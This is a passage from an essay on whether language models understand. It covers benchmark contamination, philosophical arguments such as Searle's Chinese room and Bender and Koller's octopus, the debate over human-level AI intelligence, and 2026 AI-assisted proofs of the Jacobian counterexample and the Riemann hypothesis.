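The simplest precaution is to use questions that didn't exist when the model was trained. Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did extremely well on programming problems published before 2021, when its training data ended, and much worse on later ones. The earlier problems, or very similar ones, had probably been in its training text. But new questions can still closely resemble old ones. Lappin reports that models trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another do well on new questions from the collection they trained on, but their accuracy drops quickly on questions from elsewhere. He takes this as a sign of powerful pattern recognition rather than deeper reasoning.

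Altering a familiar question shows what the answer depends on. The Yale Review describes an experiment, also from Apple, that added irrelevant details to school word problems. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's are a bit small. The correct total is 190, because size doesn't affect the count. Every model the researchers tested did substantially worse on problems like this. A model that subtracts the five small kiwis gets 185, as one would expect if it had learned to use every number in a word problem.

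People can make the same mistake, so this alone doesn't show that the models can't reason about quantities. In a French study from around 1980, researchers told primary school children that a ship was carrying 26 sheep and 10 goats, then asked how old the captain was. Most added the numbers and answered 36. Like the models, they had learned what school problems are normally like. To compare models with people, researchers would have to give both the same altered problems, and either warn both that some details might not matter or warn neither.

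Sometimes researchers can find a problem only by examining the system itself. Mitchell mentions a network that was highly accurate at telling malignant skin lesions from benign ones in photographs, but it relied partly on rulers, which doctors had more often placed beside the malignant ones. Testing it on new photographs from the same clinic would not have exposed this, since they would have had rulers too. Examining a network can also reveal competence behind a wrong answer, as with the Llama model that had the right total and then named the wrong month. To show such competence, researchers have to check that the network uses what they find inside it.

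Results on real work avoid many of these difficulties. A client's project is usually new, nobody designed it to suit or trick a machine, and the client judges the result. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to this than any exam. Mitchell cautions that a job is more than a collection of separate tasks, because the worker must see how the tasks fit together and adapt when circumstances change. An agent that completes 41 per cent of freelance projects has shown that it can do those projects, but not that it could hold the freelancer's job. To test that, someone would have to leave it in the job for several months, with the same clients, and count the mistakes that a person would have caught.

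## Whether understanding has to be of the human kind

An agent could do a freelancer's job for months without a serious mistake, and a critic could still say that it understood none of the work. Whether the critic is right depends on what "understanding" means. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) warns that people make bad arguments when they treat words such as "understanding" and "meaning" as if each named a single thing. In the autocomplete dispute, "understanding" has at least four senses.

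### Four senses of the word

Take someone who understands the sentence "The lake has frozen". She can link the words to things by pointing to the lake and the ice. She also has a world model, which lets her work out that a child could probably walk across but a lorry would fall through. She can explain that water expands when it freezes, and apply this to a burst pipe. She also consciously experiences grasping the sentence's meaning, which she would not if she heard it in a language she didn't know.

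| Sense | Does good work require it? | Does the definition depend on people? |
|---|---|---|
| Linking words to things | Yes for work with physical objects, often no for work on text or numbers | No, since a sheepdog links whistles to movements |
| Having a world model | Yes, once the work leaves familiar conditions | No, since a rat can learn the layout of a maze |
| Explaining and applying | Applying, yes; explaining, only if someone needs the explanation | Partly, because we expect the two to go together as they do in people |
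| Conscious grasp | Not for any task that we judge by its result | Largely, because each of us knows it from our own case |

A world model matters for work, as an experiment by Vafa and colleagues shows. Their models, trained on taxi rides, found good routes until a detour forced them off the usual ones. Conscious understanding matters when it is part of what someone wants. Someone who wants a friend's sympathy wants the friend to feel something, and a machine that feels nothing would not give her that, even if it chose its words perfectly.

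### The Chinese room

The best-known argument that a computer can't understand language comes from the philosopher John Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). Searle was responding to claims about a program from Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives badly burned, and he storms out without paying. The program could answer that he didn't eat the hamburger, although the story never says so. Some researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

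Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing, which the people outside call a script, a story and some questions. Rules in English tell him which symbols to pass out in response, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call what he passes out "answers", and the rules are so good that his answers are indistinguishable from a native speaker's. He answers questions about English stories equally well, but he understands those stories and not a word of the Chinese ones. By following the rules, he does everything that a computer running them as a program would do, so Searle concluded that running a program can't be enough for understanding.

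One reply is that the man is only part of a system, which also includes the rules and his notes, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules, do all the work in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. If his critics say that a second system in the man's head understands it, Searle replies that this system has only the information that "squiggle squiggle" is followed by "squoggle squoggle". He adds that, by their standard, his stomach might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

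Searle's answer assumes that nothing inside the man could understand Chinese unless the man did, which isn't obvious. A computer can simulate a second computer that can open files the first one can't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes a thought experiment by the philosopher David Cole that reverses Searle's. Cole imagines that each of his neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it absurd that squirting chemicals at each other could produce someone who understands English, and they would be wrong. Cole concludes that we shouldn't trust our intuitions about what the parts of a system can produce together.

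Scale makes those intuitions even less reliable. GPT-3 uses nearly all of its 175 billion parameters to produce each token. A man doing one multiplication per second, without sleeping, would need about 5,500 years to produce one token. Searle's logic doesn't depend on speed, but we learn little about whether a process of that size could amount to understanding by picturing a man with a rule book.

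Other critics argued that the computer's symbols would be connected to the world if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle replies that the camera would only send the man in the room more symbols, and that he wouldn't know they came from a camera. Critics also proposed a program that simulated every neuron in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle says a man could do the same by opening and closing valves in a huge set of water pipes, and neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. Searle accepts that if a robot had a simulated brain and behaved exactly like a human, it would be rational to believe that it understood. But he thinks we would drop that belief if we learned that a formal program produced the behaviour.

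Another reply to Searle is that we know other people's minds only from their behaviour, so we should judge computers the same way. He answers that he is asking what understanding is, not how we detect it. A further reply is that engineers may someday build machines with whatever causal powers the brain has. Searle agrees, but says this gives up the claim he was attacking, that the right program is enough by itself for understanding.

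Searle accepted that machines can think, because he considered brains to be machines. He thought that Martians made of different stuff might think too, just as some chemistry without chlorophyll might carry out photosynthesis. But he never supplied a test for the causal powers he considered necessary for thought.

Much of the disagreement is about whether simulated understanding is real understanding. A simulated pocket calculator gives real sums, but simulated digestion doesn't digest any food. If understanding means having a world model or applying a concept to a new case, it is like calculation, because a program that does these things in a simulation has actually done them. If it means consciously grasping something, it may be more like digestion, and people who find the Chinese room convincing usually have something like this sense in mind.

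Searle also assumed that the room's answers were perfect. If his argument works, it supports the third premise of the autocomplete argument, that a system that only predicts tokens doesn't understand. But it undermines the fourth premise, that a system without understanding can't do the work of a person who has it, because the room does a Chinese reader's work without understanding. Since Searle already assumed perfect answers, good performance alone can't refute him. Nonzero's *Yes, AIs ‘understand’ things* says that language models have "fatally undermined" the Chinese room, but only evidence about how the models work inside could do that.

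### An octopus on a telegraph cable

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) made the argument about form and meaning that the stochastic parrots paper later relied on. They hold that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and talk through an undersea telegraph cable. A very clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen anything above the water, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. Eventually it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

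This works for the octopus in small talk. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) explains that if A asks how to build a catapult for coconuts or what to do about an approaching bear, the octopus would need to grasp A's situation to answer convincingly. In Bender and Koller's view, it can't, because it has never connected the words to coconuts or bears. They also define understanding as linking what a speaker says to what the speaker intends to communicate, so a system that handles only the signals does not understand by their definition.

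*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out that the octopus's answers could lack meaning even if they were sensible in every situation. That claim is close to Searle's. But Bender and Koller also expected the octopus's answers to reveal its lack of understanding, which Searle never expected of the room, and their prediction has held up poorly for language models. A current chatbot can explain how to build a catapult from branches and rope. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the octopus had only two islanders to listen to, while a chatbot's training text includes descriptions of coconuts, levers and catapults by thousands of people who have handled them.

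*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) suggests that text might connect a system to the world because a capable enough reader can form hypotheses about what sort of process produced it. An octopus with an underwater Wikipedia might guess that things above the surface fall, break and float, since this would explain much of what it had read. The paper leaves open whether the original octopus could represent a catapult, because it is unclear whether that octopus could reason about one in unusual conditions.

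*Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) observes that the octopus argument is most convincing to people who assume that a word can be about a thing only through a causal or informational link to it. Some philosophers propose that a matching structure could connect words to things instead. Suppose a letter mentions three towns by code names and gives the travel times between them as 10, 20 and 25 minutes. A reader with a map could work out which town is which, provided that only one group of three towns fits those times. If every journey took 20 minutes, the times would not be enough to tell the towns apart.

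Researchers have looked for such a match between words and pictures. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2023) starts from a second thought experiment by Bender and Koller, in which a model trains on text and, separately, on photographs without captions. It must then say how many dogs are jumping in a picture. Bender and Koller expected it to fail because nothing had connected the word "dog" to the dogs in the photographs. But the study found that language models and vision models arrange their internal representations in similar ways. If "dog" is close to "wolf" and far from "lorry" in one, the same tends to be true in the other. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) likewise reports that a mapping from one kind of model to the other can find the right visual concept from the word alone.

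These results show that text carries much of the information needed to link words to what things look like, but not that a text-only model makes the link. The researchers fit the mapping themselves, starting from words and pictures they have already matched.

### What images and tools change

Most current assistants are also trained on images, so the argument from form alone no longer applies to them. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) accepts that argument under some common definitions of "meaning", but says the argument supports no strong prediction about models trained on pictures or fine-tuned to produce something other than text. Searle would say that the pictures are just more symbols, as he said of the input from the robot's camera. But he was addressing whether the machine understands anything, and he didn't dispute that the camera connects the machine's symbols to things.

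Having images doesn't guarantee that a model will link words to things correctly. In *Do LLMs already have human-level intelligence?*, a February 2026 discussion on the philosophy blog Leiter Reports, a commenter described a test by the statistician Gary Smith, who had asked chatbots for a picture of a possum with its body parts labelled. They drew the animal well, but the labels were more or less random, and one "ear" label pointed to a foot. A commenter who works on computer vision replied that developers had trained the visual parts separately, largely on captions, and attached them afterwards. Captions rarely say where an animal's ear is. He expected better training data to solve the problem within about three years.

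Tools link a model's words to the world more directly. When a coding agent writes a command to delete a file, the file disappears, and if it doesn't exist, the agent gets an error message. The command is then about that file in a fairly ordinary sense, without a human reader having to interpret it. The octopus is a good analogy for a base model trained on text, but a poor one for an agent that builds a program, runs it and finds out whether it works.

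Some knowledge is never written down. Brian Leiter, a legal philosopher who runs the blog, said that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. Models train on judges' opinions, which give legal reasons, but judges' decisions sometimes rest on unstated views about policy or politics. Another participant replied that the models therefore lack knowledge, not intelligence, because a law student who had read every published opinion would have the same problem and would need to spend time with judges to solve it.

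### Turing's oral exam and Dennett's slogan

The idea of a non-human kind of thinking predates all of these arguments. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) proposed replacing the question of whether machines can think with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. He then objected that a machine might lose his game because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is "very different from what a man does". He called this objection very strong, but said it need not trouble anyone if a machine could play the game well.

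Turing thought that passing his test would count in a machine's favour, but that failing it might show only that the machine was unlike us. A man pretending to be a computer would also fail at once, because he is slow and inaccurate at arithmetic, but nobody would conclude that he couldn't think.

Turing compared the game to an oral exam, which tests whether a student understands something or has learned it "parrot fashion". In his example, a machine has written a sonnet that begins "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day", and the examiner asks whether "a spring day" would do as well. The machine says it wouldn't scan. The examiner then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, and the machine answers that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the examiner points out that Christmas is a winter's day, the machine says the phrase means a typical one. These questions test the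 third sense of "understanding", because a memorised definition of a sonnet isn't enough to answer them. Questions like these would probably have caught the model that correctly defined an ABAB rhyme scheme and then chose a word that didn't rhyme.

The philosopher Daniel Dennett used the phrase "competence without comprehension" for doing something well without understanding it. His examples came from evolution, which produces eyes and wings without understanding what they are for, and from Turing's work. A computer can do perfect arithmetic without knowing what arithmetic is, and people can do something similar. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Turing wrote step-by-step programs in English during the Second World War for human clerks, then called "computers", who did not need to know what their calculations were for. He also wrote a chess program that someone could carry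 out on paper without knowing that the symbols stood for chess moves.

The clerks show that people can do useful work without understanding it. But somebody had to understand the problem and write the instructions. Critics can say that for a language model, the people who wrote the training text did this. That answer is better for tasks that resemble the text than for tasks nobody had done before.

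Dennett thought that comprehension comes in degrees and that nature builds it out of many smaller competences. If he was right, the slogan fits a calculator better than a system that can also explain its answer, notice a mistake and apply the idea elsewhere. On his view, a model that could do all of this reliably would already comprehend to some extent.

### Using people as the yardstick

Millière and Rathkopf use the term "mechanistic chauvinism" for a bias that can affect people even when a model performs as well as humans do. People with this bias take any substantial difference between the model's method and the human one as evidence that the model's method isn't general, and conclude that the model isn't really competent. Millière and Rathkopf summarize this attitude with the slogan that all cognitive kinds are human ones.

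The charge of bias applies to someone who denies that a model can add because it adds by rotating around a circle instead of carrying. But many criticisms of language models give evidence about how general a model's method is, such as the fact that its method of addition breaks down on longer numbers, and calling these criticisms biased doesn't answer them.

Millière and Rathkopf argue that human abilities should serve as a template for investigating models, an idea they borrow from the philosopher Ali Boyle, and not as a list of conditions that every mind must meet. They are responding to the objection that it seems reasonable to measure models against people, since humans are the only undisputed example of a mind that thinks with language, and models learned from human text. They agree that research has to start with people. But they think researchers may need to revise the template as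 they learn more about the models, and could end up with categories that don't fit people at all.

Millière and Rathkopf also want questions about a model's abilities to be answerable by evidence. If "reasoning" by definition requires neurons, no computer could reason and no experiment would be relevant. They therefore recommend comparing procedures, regardless of the material that carries them out. Searle would not accept this, because he thought the brain's material makes a causal difference. Their rule is sensible for the senses of "understanding" that concern what a system can do, but for conscious grasp it assumes an answer to Searle's question.

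In a 2023 article, Melanie Mitchell and David Krakauer proposed that there may be several modes of understanding. People tend to rely on compact concepts and ideas about cause and effect, which work from a few examples. Language models rely on more statistical connections than any person could hold in mind. Mitchell and Krakauer expected the models' mode to suit problems that require an enormous stock of recorded knowledge, and the human mode to suit problems with little data but a strong causal structure. In The Yale Review, Mitchell quotes the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski, who in 2023 compared ChatGPT to a space alien and asked, "if it’s not human intelligence, what is the nature of their intelligence?"

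Pierre Beckmann and Matthieu Queloz tried in 2025 to say what machine understanding would consist of. They distinguish three grades, each tied to something that researchers can look for inside a network:

- Conceptual understanding requires an internal feature that connects the many ways in which one thing can appear.
- Understanding the state of the world requires learned links between such features, and keeping track of changes.
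- Principled understanding requires a mechanism that produces many facts from one rule, replacing a store of separate facts.

Examples of each grade of understanding have already come up. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features for Texas. The Othello model keeps track of a changing board. The small networks that Nanda and colleagues trained replaced memorised sums with a general method. None of these grades is defined in terms of consciousness or human tissue, and a system can reach a grade in arithmetic without reaching it in geography.

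Beckmann and Queloz still consider the result very unlike human understanding, because models often run several mechanisms side by side. Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer to the question about Dallas came partly from an inference and partly from a shortcut. A person who has worked out a rule usually stops relying on the shortcut, but in a model both can affect the answer, and the shortcut may determine it when the wording changes. Showing that a model contains a general mechanism therefore doesn't show that the model will use it.

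### Inferring intelligence from behaviour

In a February 2026 *Nature* commentary, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues argue that the evidence clearly shows it does. The four, all then at the University of California San Diego, work in philosophy, computer science, linguistics and data science. We infer other people's intelligence from their conversation, behaviour and problem-solving, they say, without looking inside their heads, and they think we should judge machines the same way.

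Johnson, writing for their university, describes three levels of evidence: passing for human in conversation; expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields; and revolutionary discovery. Chen and colleagues don't require the third, because very few people reach it, and they judged that the best models had met the first two. In a March 2025 test of the first level, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans.

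They also argue that intelligence doesn't require a body, because people would consider an alien intelligent even if it communicated only by radio. They say it doesn't require independent goals either, and Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their comparison with the Oracle of Delphi, which answered only when asked. They count a system as having a world model if it can predict what would happen in different circumstances. Ali Hasan, a reader of the blog, noted that this conflicts with the Chinese room, since the room could also answer questions about those circumstances, and that they don't address the conflict.

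Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, separates what intelligence is from how we could know that a machine has it. Chen and colleagues' comparison with other people is mainly about the second question. The philosopher Tim Maudlin argued on Daily Nous that the comparison fails even there. A large enough table of stored answers, like the one Block imagined, could in principle produce the same behaviour without any intelligence. Maudlin also made a point that is more useful for real machines, which is that a speaker's origin is evidence. In a grocery shop, we can tell at a glance that something is fruit. If we knew that many people had been making convincing fake fruit, a glance would no longer be enough, and looking more closely wouldn't be a bias.

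Suppose someone who understood grief would write a convincing letter of condolence 90 per cent of the time, and someone who didn't would manage it 5 per cent of the time. A convincing letter is then 18 times as likely from a person who understands grief as from one who doesn't. But a model trained on thousands of such letters might write one 80 per cent of the time without understanding. If it would succeed 90 per cent of the time with understanding, the ratio is only 9 to 8. The same behaviour can therefore be much weaker evidence of understanding in a model than in a person. The difference shrinks for tasks where imitating existing text is little help.

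In *AI and the human mind*, a reply published in *Nature* in April, Alfredo Vannacci (2026) objects that Chen and colleagues treat people and models as two black boxes to compare by their outputs. He says only the human mind is a black box, because nobody fully understands how it works and we have no other explanation of what people do. Engineers built the models, and he argues that their known principle, "statistical optimization of token prediction", is enough to explain their behaviour. He doesn't rule out artificial general intelligence, but to establish it he wants evidence of behaviour that the known mechanism can't fully explain.

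Vannacci is right that the two cases differ, for the reason Maudlin gave. But like the autocomplete argument, he infers how the models work from how engineers trained them. Researchers needed a separate investigation to find out how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Leon Bergen, the linguist in Chen's group, told Johnson, "we do not understand why we were successful". Turing already wanted to allow for machines like this in 1950, ones that worked although their makers couldn't satisfactorily describe how.

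The proof that Vannacci asks for is also impossible to give. Everything a computer does follows from its program, its weights and its input, so no computer could behave in a way that its mechanism didn't account for. If neuroscientists fully explained the brain, people would fail the same test without becoming any less intelligent. Turing had noticed that critics tend to find a machine's method "really rather base" once someone describes how it could do something impressive. Only an explanation that reveals a shallow mechanism, such as a small table of stored answers, is a good reason to deny that a system understands.

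Another objection, made by Daniel Story on Daily Nous, is that Chen and colleagues show the human bias they criticize. They define artificial general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can do, yet they call it anthropocentric to ask for tasks that involve a body. Rothschild (2024), in *Language and Thought*, acknowledges a similar human focus. He credits language models with "domain-general" reasoning, meaning that they can combine information from many subjects, but notes that these are the subjects people reason about. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects more to the question that Chen and colleagues address than to their answer.

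Human tasks are the right measure of whether machines can do people's work, but that standard doesn't have to require human methods. For example, an accountant's employer needs accounts that are correct by human rules, whether or not human-like reasoning produced them.

### Words that fit people better

People who say that models understand can import human assumptions too. We say that an automatic door "knows" when to open, which Searle explained by saying that our tools are extensions of our purposes. The word doesn't mislead anyone about the door, because no one expects a door to have other human abilities, such as remembering people. When a machine can talk, people more easily forget that the word is borrowed from descriptions of humans.

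Saying that someone "believes" something implies a good deal about how she will respond to new information. If a woman believes that Canberra is the capital of Australia, she will be surprised to read that it is Sydney, she can look it up, and if she is wrong, she will change her mind about related matters. A base model may give "Canberra" a high probability after "The capital of Australia is", but give "Sydney" a high probability when the same words follow the opening of a novel in which the government has moved there. Both are good predictions of text, and neither commits the model to a claim about Australia. The word "believes" fits better when the model is part of a system that looks for evidence and revises its answer when the evidence contradicts it.

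It can also be unclear what would have the belief. A commenter on Leiter Reports asked what the "it" is when we ask whether a language model is intelligent. With people, we can usually identify who has a belief by their body, but the same model weights can run thousands of conversations at once, and claims in one may contradict claims in another. We could attribute the belief to the weights, to a single conversation or to the product with its tools and saved notes, and whether the belief exists might depend on which we choose.

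Words like "understands" and "predicts" do harm when they lead people to misjudge what a model can do. A client who hears that a model "understands contract law" may expect it to notice a missing page, as a lawyer would, while one who hears that it "only predicts the next word" may expect it to be unable to draft a contract at all. Both would do better to ask which tasks the model has done, how often it failed and under what conditions.

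### Why consciousness remains open

Searle's 1980 argument was about understanding. Thirty years later he said it had shown that running a program isn't enough for consciousness either, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the original argument doesn't directly support this. A program might understand language without being conscious, and a robot might be about as conscious as a dog without understanding any language.

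Looking inside the machine doesn't settle the question. In the early eighteenth century, the philosopher Gottfried Leibniz imagined a thinking machine enlarged to the size of a mill, where a visitor would find parts pushing one another and nothing that explained perception. A visitor to an enlarged brain would likewise find only cells and chemicals. Finding a world model or a general method for addition in a network is evidence about what the network can do. Inferring consciousness from that evidence requires a theory of which processes are conscious.

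The theories disagree about whether the right organisation would be enough to give a computer mental states. Functionalists say it would, because they hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. In 1978, Block asked them to imagine the population of China telephoning each other in the pattern of a brain in pain. A consistent functionalist has to accept that the population might collectively be in pain, and many people regard this as a refutation of functionalism. No benchmark result or circuit that researchers might trace would persuade either side to change its view.

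Models' statements about their own feelings or consciousness are poor evidence. Their training text is full of people describing their feelings, so a good predictor would produce such descriptions whether or not it had feelings. A commenter on Leiter Reports added that developers have fine-tuned models to deny being conscious, which makes the denials uninformative as well.

Turing accepted that there was a mystery about consciousness, but didn't think anyone had to solve it before answering his question about machines. We can also find out whether a model can keep a company's accounts without solving it, but we would have to solve it to know whether we owe the model any consideration for its own sake. The same commenter gave that question as one of the most important reasons for asking about the model's intelligence.

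## AI proofs in mathematics as a test of the dispute

Open problems in mathematics avoid two weaknesses of most tests of machine competence. A model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found, and it can't pass just by writing fluently, because a gap makes a proof invalid. In the second half of 2026, language models solved hundreds of these problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, which had been unproven since 1859.

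### What a proof checker establishes

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, theorems and proofs. Ordinary proofs skip steps that an expert reader can fill in, but a Lean proof has to include them all. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms by a fixed set of rules. The result does not depend on who or what produced the proof.

Repeated attempts are much more useful in mathematics than in most other work because the proof checker Lean almost never accepts a wrong answer, while most checkers sometimes do. A model can fail a million times, and the one proof that passes is still almost certainly correct.

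For the same reason, we can learn little about a system from a correct proof alone. A program could list every possible string of characters, shortest first, and run each one through Lean. With unlimited time, it would prove every theorem that has a Lean proof, and nobody would say it had reasoned about any of them. But with 50 characters to choose from, there are about 10¹⁶⁹⁹ strings of 1,000 characters, and few interesting proofs are that short. Finding a proof within hours is therefore evidence of competence, because the system must have some way of picking out promising steps.

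On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) report in *On mass-produced math* that the average result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, or very roughly 1 to 20 million tokens by their estimate.

The training text may still have contained most of what a proof needed. Some problems stay open only because few people have tried them, and a model trained on many fields might find that a known result in one answers a question in another. That would be useful, but it is weaker evidence of reasoning than solving a problem that experts had worked on for decades, such as the Jacobian conjecture or the Riemann hypothesis.

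### A map that sends three points to one place

A polynomial map takes a few numbers and returns the same number of new ones, using only addition, subtraction and multiplication. The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about when such a map can be reversed. A quantity called the Jacobian determinant measures how much the map stretches space around each point. Where it isn't zero, the map is reversible locally, because two points very near each other never land in the same place. The conjecture is that if the determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, another polynomial map reverses the whole map. This is easy to prove with one variable, because a polynomial with a constant slope is a straight line, such as 3x + 5. Subtracting 5 and dividing by 3 recovers x.

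On 20 July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample in three variables. He credited another mathematician, Akhil Mathew, with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work leading to the answer. The map turns x, y and z into these three numbers:

- (1 + xy)³z + y²(1 + xy)(4 + 3xy)
- y + 3x(1 + xy)²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)
- 2x − 3x²y − x³z

The map's determinant is −2 everywhere, so the conjecture implies that the map is reversible. But it sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it cannot be reversed.

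Anyone who remembers school algebra can check this. At the second point, xy is −3/2, so 1 + xy and 4 + 3xy are both −1/2. The first formula then gives −13/16 + 9/16, which is −1/4, and the last gives 2 + 9/2 − 13/2, which is 0. Computing the determinant takes longer but is also routine. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz verified the map in Isabelle, another proof assistant, on the day of the announcement (*Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, 2026).

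Finding the map is far harder. The mathematician Terence Tao explained why in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) on his blog What's new. The formulas have degree up to seven, so the determinant could have terms up to degree 18. That allows about 1,300 coefficients besides the constant, all of which must cancel to zero. A general polynomial of degree seven in three variables has only 120 coefficients, so the three formulas have only 360 to adjust. Tao says the example looks like "a massive miracle" when written out like this, and he thought brute force was highly unlikely to find it. Even if each coefficient could only be −1, 0 or 1, there would be about 10¹⁷² maps to try.

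A searcher who knew what to look for could make the list far shorter. Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show in *Jacobian Conjecture* that a few simple properties explain which combinations of x, y and z appear in the formulas, but not the numbers in front of them.

Mathematicians soon found a geometric explanation for most of the miracle. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can come from three such pairs, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one, and this is why three points are sent to the same place. If the cubic changes slightly, its roots move only slightly, so only one pair near the original produces the new cubic. With a suitable rule for scaling the factors, multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally. The rest of the construction reduces the problem to three dimensions.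 This works only for a special choice of reduction, and Tao has no fully satisfactory geometric explanation for that part.

The formulas that looked inexplicable in July therefore come mostly from multiplying polynomials, which any mathematician understands. This doesn't reveal how Fable found them. As Zepeda-Rodriguez and colleagues point out, the AI gave no explanation with its answer.

Fable is very unlikely to have copied the map. A couple of days after the announcement, Cook asked Claude whether most mathematicians had believed the conjecture before the counterexample was found (*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere*, 2026). Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample and that the problem was still open, as one would expect from a model trained on earlier text. The exchange also shows how little one question in a chat may reveal about what a model can do when it is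 given a problem to work on.

### Seventeen million lines of Lean

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Its usual form is that the zeros of the zeta function all lie on a single line, apart from some well-understood exceptions. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson gives an easier version in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Suppose each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x. The hypothesis is that the true count of primes up to n differs from the count expected under this assumption by not much more than √n. Up to a million, the expected count is about 78,627 and the true count is 78,498. The difference is 129, while √n is 1,000.

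On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof that he had developed with Claude. It consists of 17.4 million lines of Lean, with no accompanying paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files containing around 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge also drafted a prose version with Claude, but decided not to publish it. It ran past 250,000 pages, which would take almost 14 years to read at 50 pages a day.

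Alpöge's four-page note describes the mathematics only in fragments. According to Maier's summary, the argument derives from Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a similar hypothesis about curves over finite number systems. The method limits how many points a curve can have by constructing a polynomial with a repeated zero at every one of them. For example, a polynomial of degree 600 has at most 600 zeros, counting repeats, so if it has a tenfold zero at every point of the curve, the curve has at most 60 points.

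Whole numbers have no obvious counterpart to a tenfold zero. Alpöge credits Claude with the decisive idea of imitating repeated zeros with a long chain of "theta lifts", a known technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another.

Only a machine could check a proof of this length, so volunteers concentrated on whether the machines were checking the right statement. A file could define "Riemann hypothesis" as 1 = 1 and then prove that. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, explains how they ruled this out. Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, already contained a statement of the hypothesis that experts had vetted. Two independent programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly that statement.

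The other worry was a bug in Lean itself. Aaronson mentions that past kernel bugs have allowed proofs that 0 = 1. The volunteers therefore ran several checkers written by different people in different programming languages. Two of these, con-leche and con-ron, come with a proof that they cannot accept a false theorem. Con-leche checked the whole proof in 3 minutes 15 seconds on 64 processor threads and accepted it (Sutherland, 2026, *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

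A valid proof this long is hard to reconcile with the argument that a language model's mistakes must accumulate until long answers fail. If each line had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, and nobody repaired any, all 17.4 million lines would be right about once in 36 million tries. Alpöge and Claude must have been correcting mistakes along the way, which Lean makes easier by reporting the lines that fail. Because the model had help from a checker and an expert, the proof doesn't show whether a model could write 17 million lines unaided.

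It is harder to establish how much the expert contributed. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a Quanta Magazine report that contrasts Alpöge's repeated, expert-guided work with OpenAI's October results, most of which came from a single prompt. The October results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do with little help. The division of credit for the Riemann proof also depends on the account of Alpöge, who works for the company that makes Claude.

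### Counterexamples and general proofs

In August 2026, after a run of successes that included the Jacobian map, the mathematician Timothy Gowers asked in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?* (2026) whether models were especially good at finding counterexamples. He observed that models could also prove difficult statements, but that nearly all the most famous problems they had solved by then were solved by counterexample. If that pattern were general, it would help critics. A system might find a counterexample, which is a single object, by trying a great many candidates, whereas a proof of a general statement has to cover infinitely many cases at once.

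Gowers warned that it isn't always clear what counts as a counterexample. For example, Vinogradov proved that every odd number beyond some point is the sum of three primes. One could call that cut-off point a counterexample to the claim that there are exceptions beyond every point, but no mathematician would, because Vinogradov's effort went into the sums of primes and the cut-off point was an afterthought.

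OpenAI's October release gives little support to the idea. Leech and colleagues count 78 counterexamples among its 372 results, or 21 per cent. Reclassifying borderline cases like Vinogradov's could change that figure somewhat, but most of the results would still be general proofs. The Riemann result is also a general proof.

Gowers had also reasoned that if models were better than every human at every aspect of mathematics, their speed would produce much more of a flood of results. OpenAI's release eight weeks later was a flood by any earlier standard, but the model also failed often. OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems and included 372 in the release. It counted 63 per cent of those 372 as fully solved, which is about 234 problems, or 6 per cent of all those posed.

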